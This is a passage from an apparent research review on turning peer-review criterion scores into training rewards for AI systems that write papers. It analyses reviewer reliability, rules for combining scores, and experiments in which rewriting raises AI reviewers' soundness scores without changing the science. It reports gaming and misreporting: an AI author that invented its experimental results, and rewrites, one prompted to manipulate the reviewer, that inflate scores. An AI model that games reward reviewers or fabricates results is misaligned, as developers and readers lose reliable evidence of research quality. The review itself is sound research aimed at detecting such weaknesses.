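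Favouritism towards friends doesn't fully explain this, since reviewers at co-authorship distance 2 had little to gain but still gave higher scores than those further away. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that researchers who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and trust the same methods. This is plausible, but co-authorship distance and the reviewers' other characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation among reviewers of the same manuscript. Schools of thought could matter more than this suggests, because distance is a crude measure of scientific outlook, but the data don't show that they account for most of the disagreement.

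The study also did not test whether reviewers followed the instruction to ignore novelty, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that some did not. If some reviewers marked down dull papers anyway, the recommendations would measure more than validity, and reviewers' disagreements would partly be the usual ones about what is interesting. Testing this would require comparing PLOS ONE recommendations with separate ratings of each manuscript's novelty.

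With each reviewed paper, the journal eLife publishes an assessment that separately describes the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence, using a fixed vocabulary for each. Researchers who tested the vocabulary found that many readers did not rank the words in the order of strength eLife intended, which is unsurprising when neighbouring levels have names as close as "compelling" and "convincing". Numeric scores have a clear order, but two reviewers can still mean different things by a 3.

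NIH's 2025 form also scores importance separately from rigour, but it gives rigour and feasibility a single score, even though a flawless design may be impractical for a small laboratory. The estimates by Prakash and colleagues used scores from the old form, so they don't show whether reviewers keep importance and rigour apart on the new one. A halo effect could help explain why Black applicants scored worse on every criterion of the old form, but so could unequal support over their careers.

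### Different standards for the same criterion

Even a reviewer with no halo effect has to decide what counts as sound. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, classify ten review criteria by whether reviewers could check them against reliable evidence at the time of the decision. They place only completeness of reporting in their most reliable category. They consider the evidence for technical correctness and adequate methods limited, because reviewers can catch some errors while others stay hidden for years. They think no reliable standard exists at decision time for novelty, significance or clarity. These classifications are judgements, not measurements, but they give soundness one advantage over contribution, because more work could establish at least some facts about whether a paper is sound.

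They also list reasons why reviewers apply a criterion differently. For correctness, these include familiarity with the topic, expertise, effort and the means to check the work. For the adequacy of methods, they include the reviewer's preferences and views about which research is worth pursuing. ICLR's soundness score covers both criteria, so a low score may mean that the reviewer found an error or dislikes this kind of experiment.

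Some of these differences are legitimate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2009 study of funding panels by Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, who found that panelists considered a decision fair when they judged each proposal by the standards most appropriate to its field. A 3 for a proof and a 3 for a set of interviews may both be correct but mean different things. Other differences arise within one field. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention neuroscientists who disagree about whether findings in mice generalize to humans. One reviewer may therefore give a 3 to a claim about people based on mouse data, while another gives it a 1.

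No function of the scores can repair this. Suppose reviewer r's soundness score is

x = s + t_r + e,

where s is the paper's soundness by some agreed standard, t_r is the effect of this reviewer's own standard on papers of this kind, and e is random error. The mapping f receives only x and cannot tell a paper with a higher s from a reviewer with a higher t_r. If soundness has a fixed weight, doubling it doubles the effect of all three terms. Collecting more reviews reduces e, but if most of the available reviewers belong to one school of thought, the average settles on that school's standard.

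Standards can also change with the instructions. Under the rubric for the FARS papers, a hypothesis that the experiments clearly refuted counted as a full contribution, and papers had to make a bounded claim instead of offering broad coverage. A paper that scored 3 for soundness under that rubric might have scored 2 at ICLR. A developer who mixes scores from several venues trains the reward model on several definitions of soundness.

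### What a reward can expect from the score

The soundness score is a distinct measurement only in part. The gap between soundness and presentation for AI-written papers and the separate changes after authors' replies are the best signs that reviewers distinguish it from the other criteria. The weakest point is agreement. If 0.19, the PLOS ONE figure, is typical of judgements about validity, the reliability of an average over n independent reviewers is

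n × 0.19 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.19).

This gives a reliability of 0.32 for two reviewers and 0.48 for four, and reaching 0.8 takes about 17 reviewers. A developer who asks people to review a few of a system's papers cannot learn much about the soundness of any one paper. A reward model trained on thousands of reviews averages out much of this noise, but it keeps any halo effect that reviewers share.

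ICLR publishes its reviews, so a developer can run the two-reviewer test before using the scores. If one reviewer's soundness score predicts another's presentation score almost as well as it predicts the other's soundness score, a model trained on soundness scores will mostly learn what reviewers generally approve of. Giving soundness a separate weight or a minimum score would then do little for rigour. Even if the scores pass, the test doesn't show how they would respond to papers written to raise them.

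Checking papers against their source material is a more direct measure of soundness. The FARS reviewers had to compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw results to look for problems such as fabricated results, invented citations and faulty experimental design. They flagged problems in 47 of the 282 reviews. The share was 43.5% among reviews with an overall rating of 0 and 2.0% among those with a rating of 6. Reviewers may have rated papers lower because they found problems, or they may have looked harder for problems in papers they already disliked.

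Even with the evidence in front of them, reviewers did not all find the same problems. The 47 flags covered 39 papers, so at most eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer, although 95 of the 140 papers had at least two reviews. Some of the flagged papers had only one review, so these counts don't give a rate of disagreement, but they suggest that one clean audit is weak evidence that a paper has no serious faults. A second person can check a problem reported in an audit, such as a number in the paper that doesn't match the logs, but can't check a soundness score of 2 without knowing what the reviewer meant by it.

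## Turning review scores into a training reward

CycleResearcher, which trains an AI author directly on review scores, uses only the overall rating as its reward. LDC rewards three criteria separately. Several other systems use review scores to compare or revise papers without training on them.

### Reward models from AI reviewers

Much of the reinforcement learning on review data trains reviewers, not authors. These AI reviewers matter here because a developer can use them as reward models. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, rewarded a reviewer by

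exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

where s is the mean human rating of the paper, ŝ is the AI reviewer's rating, and σ controls how fast the reward falls as the two move apart. With this reward alone the reviews became generic, so the researchers added a second reward from a model that compared each review with a reference review. They also found that the ratings could collapse to around 6 unless the reviewer first learned from examples. An author could learn nothing from such a reviewer, because every draft would earn the same reward. To make this less likely, they used fewer papers with ratings of 5 to 6 and more with extreme ratings.

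*ProReviewer* also learns to match the mean overall rating. Neither reviewer gives separate criterion scores, so a developer using either as a reward model could reward only the overall rating.

A reward model can predict citations instead of imitating reviewers. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. They converted a paper's citation count c into a target rating, min(10, c/5), and rewarded the model for ratings close to the target, with a bonus for giving at least 7 to papers that later had more than 150 citations. They tested it on the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with citations, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. But citations measure attention, which unsound papers can also attract, so this target gives authors little extra reason to be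 rigorous.

### Training an author on the overall rating

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two models that the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* describes, an author model and a reviewer model that supplies its reward. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, was trained on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. For each new paper, it writes several simulated reviews, starting with the harshest, and each review gives scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The reward is the mean of the overall ratings and does not include the criterion scores.

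To train the author, Weng and colleagues gave it the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers and had it write three papers from each list. The paper with the highest reward became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser. Training then adjusted the author to reduce

log(1 + e^−(q_win − q_lose − γ))

where q is a constant times the average log-probability that the author gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of a paper, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The ratings themselves do not appear in this formula. They only determine which paper wins, so a lead of 0.1 points and a lead of 2 points have the same effect. With this kind of training, two ways of combining scores give different results only if they rank the drafts differently.

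Weng and colleagues also had the author invent its experimental results, to save the time of running real experiments. The reward could therefore favour an experiment that was better designed or better described, but not one that was better carried out. The table shows the papers' scores from CycleReviewer, followed by those from three human experts.

| Papers | Scored by | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall |
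|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences, by people | CycleReviewer | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 5.69 |
| Preprints, by people | CycleReviewer | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 | 5.24 |
| CycleResearcher, smallest model | CycleReviewer | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 5.36 |
| The AI Scientist | CycleReviewer | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 | 4.31 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | Human experts | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
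| The AI Scientist | Human experts | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer gave papers with invented results almost exactly the same soundness score as preprints by human researchers. It reads only the text of a paper, so it cannot check whether the experiments took place. Rewarding its soundness score separately would not have fixed this.

The author's papers averaged 5.12 before reinforcement learning, so the training added 0.24 points. Weng and colleagues report the effect of this training only on the overall rating and the acceptance rate, so the figures don't show which qualities of the papers improved. The training also needed an extra term that kept the author close to the winning papers. Without it, the text became repetitive and full of errors, and the average was 4.91, lower than before reinforcement learning.

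Selection raised the rating far more than training did. Choosing the best of 100 drafts raised CycleReviewer's average rating from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 for accepted papers written by people. The human experts rated ten papers selected this way at 4.8, below the 5.5 average for ICLR 2024 submissions. The experts did not rate any unselected drafts, so selection may have improved the papers a little or not at all, but most of the apparent gain disappeared when the experts did the rating.

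### Selecting and revising papers by review scores

The AI Scientist did worse than CycleResearcher in both comparisons. It uses existing language models to choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced an automated reviewer that gives the same three criterion scores, an overall rating and a decision. In one version, a paper counted as accepted if its overall rating was at least 6.

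*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the reviewer, which combines five reviews and a final decision by a model acting as area chair. The researchers used its ratings to compare versions of their system, and found that newer language models and more computing time produced better papers. They did not train the paper-writing model on the ratings. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores best is still selecting by review score, and that choice affects every paper the system writes afterwards.

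The researchers tested the reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, about the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment, but it made the opposite mistakes. It accepted 52% of rejected papers, compared with 17% for human reviewers, and rejected 17% of accepted papers, compared with 52% for human reviewers. In a sample where 44% of papers were accepted, these rates mean that the conference accepted about 56% of the papers that the reviewer would accept. Accepting a bad paper is the more harmful error for a developer who searches many drafts for a good one, because the search stops at whatever the reviewer accepts.

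People, not the reviewer, chose the three papers that the team submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop. They checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, the code ran and implemented the idea, and the formatting was correct. One paper received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers, high enough for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

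*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward at an earlier stage, when the system is writing code for an experiment. A language model scores each program from 0 to 1 on how closely the code and its output follow the research plan. The system keeps a collection of the best programs, edits them and replaces the lowest-scoring ones. A program that faithfully carries out a badly designed experiment can earn a 1, so the score does not measure soundness. The system then edits its report and finishes with another reward-based evaluation. Automated reviewers gave the finished papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and human reviewers gave them 3.8.

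*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper up to five times. In two of its three set-ups, an AI reviewer writes the comments that guide a revision and scores the result. In the third, the author follows a fixed instruction to review its own paper and never sees the reviewer's comments or scores. The third set-up is a useful comparison because a score that rises only when the author has seen the reviewer's comments may reflect that reviewer's tastes. Before relying on the scores, the researchers also tested several automated reviewers against conference reviews of 650 ICLR papers. The Stanford Reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the conference scores, so they did not account for much of the variation in human ratings, even for ordinary submissions.

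### Separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) generates research ideas, each consisting of a method and an experiment plan. It trains three reward models to score an idea's novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (how likely the idea is to improve experimental results). The training data came from ICLR and NeurIPS papers and reviews from 2023 and 2024. Only the 2023 novelty scores came directly from reviews. The language model Llama 3 inferred all the other scores from the papers and the reviewers' comments.

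The researchers checked the reward models against experts' scores for 90 new ideas. The correlations were 0.74 for novelty, 0.77 for effectiveness and 0.83 for feasibility. Novelty was also the criterion the experts agreed on least.

LDC trains a separate adjustment to the language model, called a controller, for each criterion instead of adding the three rewards together during training. A user can turn each controller up or down when the system writes, which shows the effect of optimizing one criterion. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 10.

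| Controller in use | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Novelty | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| All three, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| All three, strengths that vary by sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Each controller raised its own criterion by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so the rewards acted on different qualities. But raising one score could lower others. Ideas written with the feasibility controller were less novel and scored lower overall than ideas written with no controller. When the researchers turned the novelty controller up from 1 to 4, novelty rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

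Human experts confirmed only part of the gain from using all three controllers with varying strengths. They scored the resulting ideas higher than ideas generated without controllers on novelty (5.7 against 5.2) and feasibility (6.4 against 5.7), but slightly lower on effectiveness (5.4 against 5.5). Effectiveness is the closest of the three criteria to a judgement about evidence, and an untested idea offers little evidence to judge. LDC shows that a developer can reward criteria separately, but soundness is not one of its criteria.

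### Criterion scores for AI-written papers

*ScientistOne* (2026) reports overall and criterion scores for finished papers. An automated reviewer built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored papers by several AI author systems, with three runs on each of five tasks. The table gives the average of all runs and, for two systems, also the average of only the strongest run for each task. The overall rating is on a scale from 1 to 10, and each criterion is scored from 1 to 4.

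| System | Soundness | Quality | Originality | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw, all runs | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| AI Scientist v2, all runs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| AI Scientist v2, best of 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| AI-Researcher, all runs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| AI-Researcher, best of 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Every system in the study, including ScientistOne itself, scored highest on clarity and lowest on soundness. The reviewer complained most often that papers left out comparisons with published methods and measured a substitute for the quantity of interest. Both problems would take more experiments to fix, so a developer who wanted better papers from these systems would do best to reward soundness.

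Choosing the best of three runs raised the overall rating by 0.9 points for AI Scientist v2 and 0.6 for AI-Researcher, but raised no criterion by more than about 0.1. At ICLR, an extra point on one criterion adds about 0.4 to the rating of a weak paper, so gains this small should add less than 0.2. The review forms differ, and the averages cover only five tasks, but selection seems to have mostly picked papers whose overall rating was high for reasons not reflected in the criterion scores.

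Soundness and quality also have identical averages in every row. If the reviewer uses both scores for the same judgement, an equally weighted sum of the four criteria counts that judgement twice, which the developer may not have intended.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) rates the writing of AI Scientist v2 much lower than the Gemini-based reviewer did. It gives three of the system's papers an average of 1.67 for soundness and 1.50 for presentation, while the Gemini-based reviewer gave the system 1.5 for soundness and 3.1 for clarity. A reward for the weakest criterion would push the system towards better experiments under the Gemini-based reviewer and better writing under the other. The samples were small and the papers different, but the gap in writing scores is so large that the reviewers probably account for some of it.

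The same evaluation gave Jr. AI Scientist's own three papers an average of 2.75 on each of the three criteria. The best paper scored 3.00 on each, and the worst scored 2.50. When a reviewer gives a paper the same score on every criterion, a developer cannot change the reward by reweighting the scores, as long as the weights add up to 1. The researchers concluded that review scores alone were not enough for evaluation and that people should inspect papers for invented content.

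### Rules for combining the scores

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes a common kind of reward in which a language model scores an output on several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness, citation quality and clarity. Changing the scalarization, the formula that combines these scores into one reward, can reverse the order of two papers even if everyone agrees on their scores.

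Let S, P and C be a paper's scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and suppose that (S, P, C) is (2, 4, 4) for paper A and (3, 3, 3) for paper B. Li, Wang and colleagues instructed their AI reviewers to give a soundness score of 2 to plausible work with "important technical gaps, missing justification, weak validation" or limitations that affect the main claims. A 3 means that the work is mostly sound and any concerns are moderate or not central. Paper A is therefore excellent in presentation and contribution but has a serious weakness in soundness, while paper B is good on all three criteria.

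| Rule | Reward | Paper A | Paper B | Preferred paper | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Mean of the reviewers' ratings | Varies | Varies | Usually A | Each reviewer |
| Equal sum | S + P + C | 10 | 9 | A | The developer, by default |
| Weighted sum | 0.3S + 0.2P + 0.5C | 3.4 | 3.0 | A | The developer |
| Fitted mapping | f(S, P, C) | About 1.2 more than B | | Probably A | Reviewers collectively |
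| Minimum | min(S, P, C) | 2 | 3 | B | Nobody, but a point counts the same on each criterion |
| Gate | S + P + C if S ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 9 | B | The developer, through the threshold |
| Constraint | S + P + C + μ(S − 3) | 10 − μ | 9 | B if μ is above 1 | Training, from the developer's threshold |

The figure for the fitted mapping assumes that each point adds about 1.2 to the rating, which is Kitch and Shah's average for papers whose other scores are 3 or 4. A scores one point higher than B on presentation and contribution and one point lower on soundness, so its predicted rating is about 1.2 higher. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because soundness may count for more or less than the average in this part of the scale.

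### What each rule costs

**Overall rating.** This rule needs no decisions from the developer, but individual ratings are noisy. Suppose A is worth 1.2 points more than B, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as at ICLR. With one reviewer per paper, B would get the higher rating about 22% of the time. With four, B would get the higher average rating about 6% of the time. Adding reviewers would not help a developer who prefers B, because it would only make A's lead more certain.

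With a **weighted sum**, the developer chooses how much each criterion counts. If the weights for soundness, presentation and contribution are a, b and c, B's lead over A is a − b − c, so B wins only if soundness has more than half of the total weight. A weight that large gives odd results for other papers. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a rigorous but trivial and almost unreadable paper scoring (4, 1, 1) earns 2.8, the same as a paper scoring (3, 3, 2), which most readers would probably prefer.

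One of the two reasons Li, Jing and colleagues give for avoiding a sum in LDC is that the gradients of different rewards can conflict. A reward's gradient is the direction in which changing the model increases that reward fastest. In their example, the gradients for feasibility, effectiveness and novelty are [1, 0], [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. With equal weights the sum is [0, ⅓], so the model improves only on effectiveness. But any single update that improved feasibility here would have made novelty worse. Because the goals themselves conflict, separate controllers only postpone the problem until the system writes, when something still has to choose the controllers' strengths.

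Their other reason is that a weighted sum can never select some compromises. Suppose three drafts have the same presentation score, and their soundness and contribution scores are (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 2). No draft is at least as good as another on both criteria. If the weights on these two criteria add up to 1, the better of the two lopsided drafts scores at least 2.5 and the balanced one scores 2, so no choice of weights selects the balanced draft. The minimum rule does select it.

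A **fitted mapping** removes the noise that comes from individual reviewers weighting criteria differently, but it keeps their shared preferences. So a developer who wants more rigour than reviewers usually ask for has to change the mapping or add another rule.

If the reward is the **minimum** criterion score, excellent writing can't make up for weak evidence. But weak writing limits the reward just as much as weak evidence does, and improving a criterion that isn't the lowest doesn't raise the reward. A paper with scores of (3, 4, 4) gets the same reward as B. The rule favours soundness only if soundness is the lowest score, as it was for the systems in the ScientistOne study. In the reviews of FARS papers, contribution had the lowest average.

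The minimum is also sensitive to random error, because one score that is too low determines the result. Suppose each score is correct half the time and otherwise one point too high or too low, with equal probability. Paper B, which deserves a 3 on everything, then has an average minimum of 2.44. Paper A's average minimum stays at 2, because its other two scores are too high to matter. The difference between the papers shrinks from 1 point to 0.44.

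A gate sets a minimum soundness score, so a paper must be sound before anything else counts. Its effect depends on the threshold. Kargaran and colleagues found that accepted poster papers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 averaged 2.87 for soundness. A threshold of 3 on the reviewers' average would therefore shut out a typical accepted paper, but a threshold of 2 would let paper A through.

Random error makes the gate unreliable for true scores near the threshold. With the errors described above and a single reviewer, B fails the gate 25% of the time and A passes it 25% of the time. With the average of four reviewers, A almost never passes, but B still fails 36% of the time because its true score equals the threshold. When averaging four reviews, the developer can lower the threshold to 2.5 so that B usually passes and A usually fails.

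A gate can also leave a weak system with nothing to learn from. If all of its drafts score below 3, they all get a reward of 0, and a method like CycleResearcher's can't pick a better and a worse draft from them. One solution is to set the reward to S for papers below the gate and S + P + C for papers that pass it. Paper A then gets 2 and paper B gets 9, and a draft that improves from 1 to 2 on soundness gets a higher reward.

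**Constraint.** Constrained optimization maximizes the average of S + P + C over all the system's papers while requiring an average soundness of at least 3. The usual method adds the term μ(S − 3) to the reward, where μ is a weight. Training raises μ while the average soundness is below 3 and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average is above 3. Training thus finds the weight needed to meet the developer's standard. Random errors in individual reviews matter less than with a gate because they largely cancel in the average.

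The weakness of this rule is that it constrains average soundness, not the soundness of each paper. Suppose the system can also write paper D, with scores of (4, 2, 3). If it writes A half the time and D the other half, its average soundness is 3 and its average sum is 9.5, compared with 9 if it always writes B. Training would settle near μ = 0.5, where A and D both earn 9.5. The system would then meet the developer's soundness standard even though half of its papers had important technical gaps. A gate would reject each of those papers, so a developer who intends to publish every paper has more reason to accept a gate's problems with noise than one who only wants to improve the system's general habits.

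## Whether better writing raises soundness scores

Ordinary reviews can't show how a soundness score responds to a rewrite, because papers with better writing often also have better research. Researchers instead take one paper, change only its wording or only its science, and compare the scores of the two versions. Recent experiments mostly used AI reviewers, which developers are also likely to use as a reward.

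### Two sensitivities

Let x(s, w) be the soundness score that a reviewer gives to research s written up as w. Let w′ be a different write-up of the same research, and let s⁻ be the research with a flaw added. Two averages over many papers then describe the score:

writing sensitivity = average of x(s, w′) − x(s, w)

science sensitivity = average of x(s, w) − x(s⁻, w)

A developer who rewards soundness wants the writing sensitivity to be close to zero and the science sensitivity to be large. Low writing sensitivity isn't enough, because a reviewer that gives every paper a 3 has a writing sensitivity of zero and its scores are useless. If a rewrite adds 0.2 points and a serious flaw lowers the score by 0.2, a system can make up for the flaw by rewriting. The same rewrite recovers only a fifth of the loss if the flaw lowers the score by a whole point.

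Changing a few words can change a paper's science. Replacing "is associated with" by "causes" doesn't alter the data, but it makes a claim that the evidence doesn't support. A fair test of whether scores respond to writing must therefore keep the claims within the evidence. Edits that overclaim can be used to test whether scores respond to the science.

### Rewriting 120 papers

Li and colleagues measured sensitivity to writing in their study of rhetoric. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed the authors' identities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper in twelve ways, heightening or toning down one of six features of the writing, such as how assertively the paper claimed novelty. This produced 2,880 rewrites, and another 1,200 combined or repeated the changes.

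Five AI reviewers scored the papers without being told which versions they had. Each rewrite's score is compared with the score the same reviewer gave the original paper under the same instructions. The table gives the average change in the overall rating for each version. For the criterion scores, it gives the gap between the heightened and toned-down versions, averaged over the standard and strict instructions.

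| Feature of the writing | Overall rating, heightened | Overall rating, toned down | Soundness gap | Contribution gap | Presentation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Novelty stance | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Breadth of scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
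| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The overall rating moves in steps of 2 points, so a change of +0.29 is equivalent to about one review in seven rising by a level. More elaborate vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect. The large effects came from how the papers presented their evidence and claims. Versions that emphasized the evidence were 13 percentage points more likely to be rated 6 or higher than versions that played it down.

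The presentation score is meant to measure writing quality, but it moved less than the other two criterion scores when the emphasis on evidence or the novelty stance changed. The soundness gap was more than five times the presentation gap for emphasis on evidence and almost three times for novelty stance. A developer who dropped presentation from the reward but kept soundness would still reward this kind of rewriting.

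The separate soundness score gives some protection. Emphasis on evidence moved the overall rating by 0.30 levels and soundness by 0.19, while the breadth of a paper's claims moved them by 0.21 and 0.07. These comparisons are rough because one level may not mean the same amount on both scales. As another rough comparison, human reviewers at ICLR gave rejected papers and accepted posters average soundness scores that were 0.36 points apart. Emphasis on evidence alone moved the AI reviewers' soundness scores by about half that much.

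The effect was also very consistent across papers. After averaging over reviewers, rewriters and instructions, the version with more emphasis on evidence received a higher overall rating for 116 of the 120 papers. The corresponding count for novelty stance was 117. For vocabulary, the more elaborate version was rated higher for 62 papers and lower for 51.

### Confident claims and the definition of soundness

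The novelty results conflict with what the soundness score is supposed to measure. ICLR defines soundness partly by whether the evidence supports the central claims, and cautious claims need less support than assertive ones. If the evidence stays the same, more cautious writing should therefore either not change the soundness score or raise it slightly. Instead, when the claims became more cautious, the AI reviewers lowered the score by 0.10 under the standard instructions and 0.09 under the strict ones. When the claims became more assertive, they raised it by 0.06 and 0.11.

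Narrowing a paper's claims to the settings it had tested lowered the contribution score by 0.16 and 0.13, which is reasonable because a narrower result is less useful to other researchers. It barely changed the soundness score. Broadening the claims raised soundness by 0.07 and 0.08, even though broader claims are harder to support.

The rewriting models were told to strengthen only claims that the paper supported. Automatic checks covered elements such as citations, equations and code, but nothing checked every sentence for changes in meaning, so some of the assertive versions may have overstated their results. That would make the higher soundness scores more worrying, since a reviewer should have marked those papers down for overstatement.

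Rewriting itself also seems to have raised scores slightly. Across the twelve rewrites, including the toned-down ones, soundness rose by an average of 0.03 points under the standard instructions and 0.05 under the strict ones. The gaps in the table exclude most of this increase because the same models rewrote both versions of each feature.

### Strict instructions

One remedy is to tell the reviewer to ignore the writing. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Reviewers became harsher under these instructions. The average overall rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and the average soundness score of the originals fell from 3.12 to 2.81.

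Li and colleagues conclude that strict review instructions do not consistently change the effect of rewriting, and some of their averages show a larger effect. Under the strict instructions, the soundness gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23 for emphasis on evidence and from 0.16 to 0.20 for novelty stance. This may be because scores under the standard instructions had little room to rise. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, gave 98% of the original papers a 6 or higher under the standard instructions and 82% under the strict ones.

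### Differences between reviewer models

A reward based on one AI reviewer has that reviewer's sensitivities, which can differ a lot from the average. The table shows the average change for each reviewer over all twelve rewrites, both rewriting models and both sets of instructions.

| AI reviewer | Overall rating | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
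| GPT-5.5 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

GPT-5.5 raised the soundness scores of rewritten papers more than three times as much as their contribution or presentation scores, so a reward based on its soundness score would be the most vulnerable to rewriting. Claude Sonnet 5 marked rewritten papers down, mostly in the overall rating. Qwen's overall rating correlated more strongly with its contribution score (about 0.7) than with its soundness score (about 0.4). Both correlations were fairly high for Gemini, and the correlation with soundness was weak for Sonnet. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust explanations based on criterion scores, because the same rewrite can raise one model's soundness score and another's contribution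 score.

The averages are small partly because they pool the heightened and toned-down versions, whose effects cancel. Soundness scores may still move a lot in both directions when a reviewer's average change is near zero. For individual papers, the change in soundness had a standard deviation between 0.23 and 0.48, depending on the reviewer, rewriter and instructions. Some of that variation is chance. In most cases each reviewer scored a manuscript only once, so an unusually low score for the original makes all twelve rewrites of it look better. Chance probably also partly explains why papers that an AI reviewer first rated low tended to score higher after rewriting, while papers it first rated high tended to score lower.

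The gain in score also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Opus 4.8 applied all six heightened changes together, the overall rating rose by 0.29 under the standard instructions and 0.46 under the strict ones. When GPT-5.5 did the same, the gains were 0.02 and 0.05. A second pass by Opus raised its gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. Giving the rewriter a review of the paper before the second pass worked no better than a second pass without one. These results cover only the overall rating, so the combined effect on soundness could be larger or smaller than the effects of single changes.

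### Other rewriting experiments

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report a similar gain in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. Two models rewrote 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers using four prompts, and three models reviewed the results. Across the 24 combinations of rewriting model, prompt and reviewing model, the overall rating rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. One rewrite cost about $0.25, far less than most new experiments.

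This is weaker evidence about writing than the rhetoric study. One of the four prompts told the rewriter to manipulate the reviewer, and the rewriter also received the AI review of the original paper. Some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, so they changed more than the writing. There was no separate soundness score, and the overall rating includes presentation and contribution. Still, the 0.45 gain is close to the gain Opus achieved under strict review.

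The successful rewrites also differed between the two experiments. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, hedges such as "may" and "typically" became more common, as did emphatic words such as "robust". In the rhetoric study, cautious framing of claims lowered ratings. A paper can contain more hedges and still present its main claim boldly, so word frequencies probably don't capture what the reviewers respond to.

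Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rephrasing a paper's abstract raised AI reviewers' scores for soundness, significance and contribution.

### Human readers

In *Writing Matters* (2024), Feld, Lines and Ross had 30 economists judge papers by PhD students, some in the original version and some after language editing. No economist saw both versions of the same paper. The economists rated the edited versions higher in quality and were more likely to accept them for a conference. Better writing can therefore raise experts' overall judgements, but those judgements include the writing itself, so they could rise even if the economists' view of the analysis stayed the same.

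Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers are harder to exploit because their biases differ. A trick that works on one person may fail on the next, whereas a single rewriting strategy raised scores across several AI models. This is a good argument about individual tastes, but it is weaker for preferences that most readers share, and the editing trial suggests that a preference for clear writing is one of them. To measure how much this preference affects soundness scores, researchers would need to give people original and edited versions of the same papers and ask for a separate score on each criterion.

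### Planting flaws in papers

Testing whether scores respond to the science requires the opposite experiment. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) define soundness as a chain of support in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper claims to contribute. A paper is sound only if every link holds. They treat soundness as independent of how convincing a paper is, since a persuasive paper can still have a broken link.

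They used a language model to break links in 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences. It made three kinds of change:

- It made a finding say more than the conclusions supported, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. One paper that had beaten text-only baselines and earlier speech models now claimed to beat all existing models.
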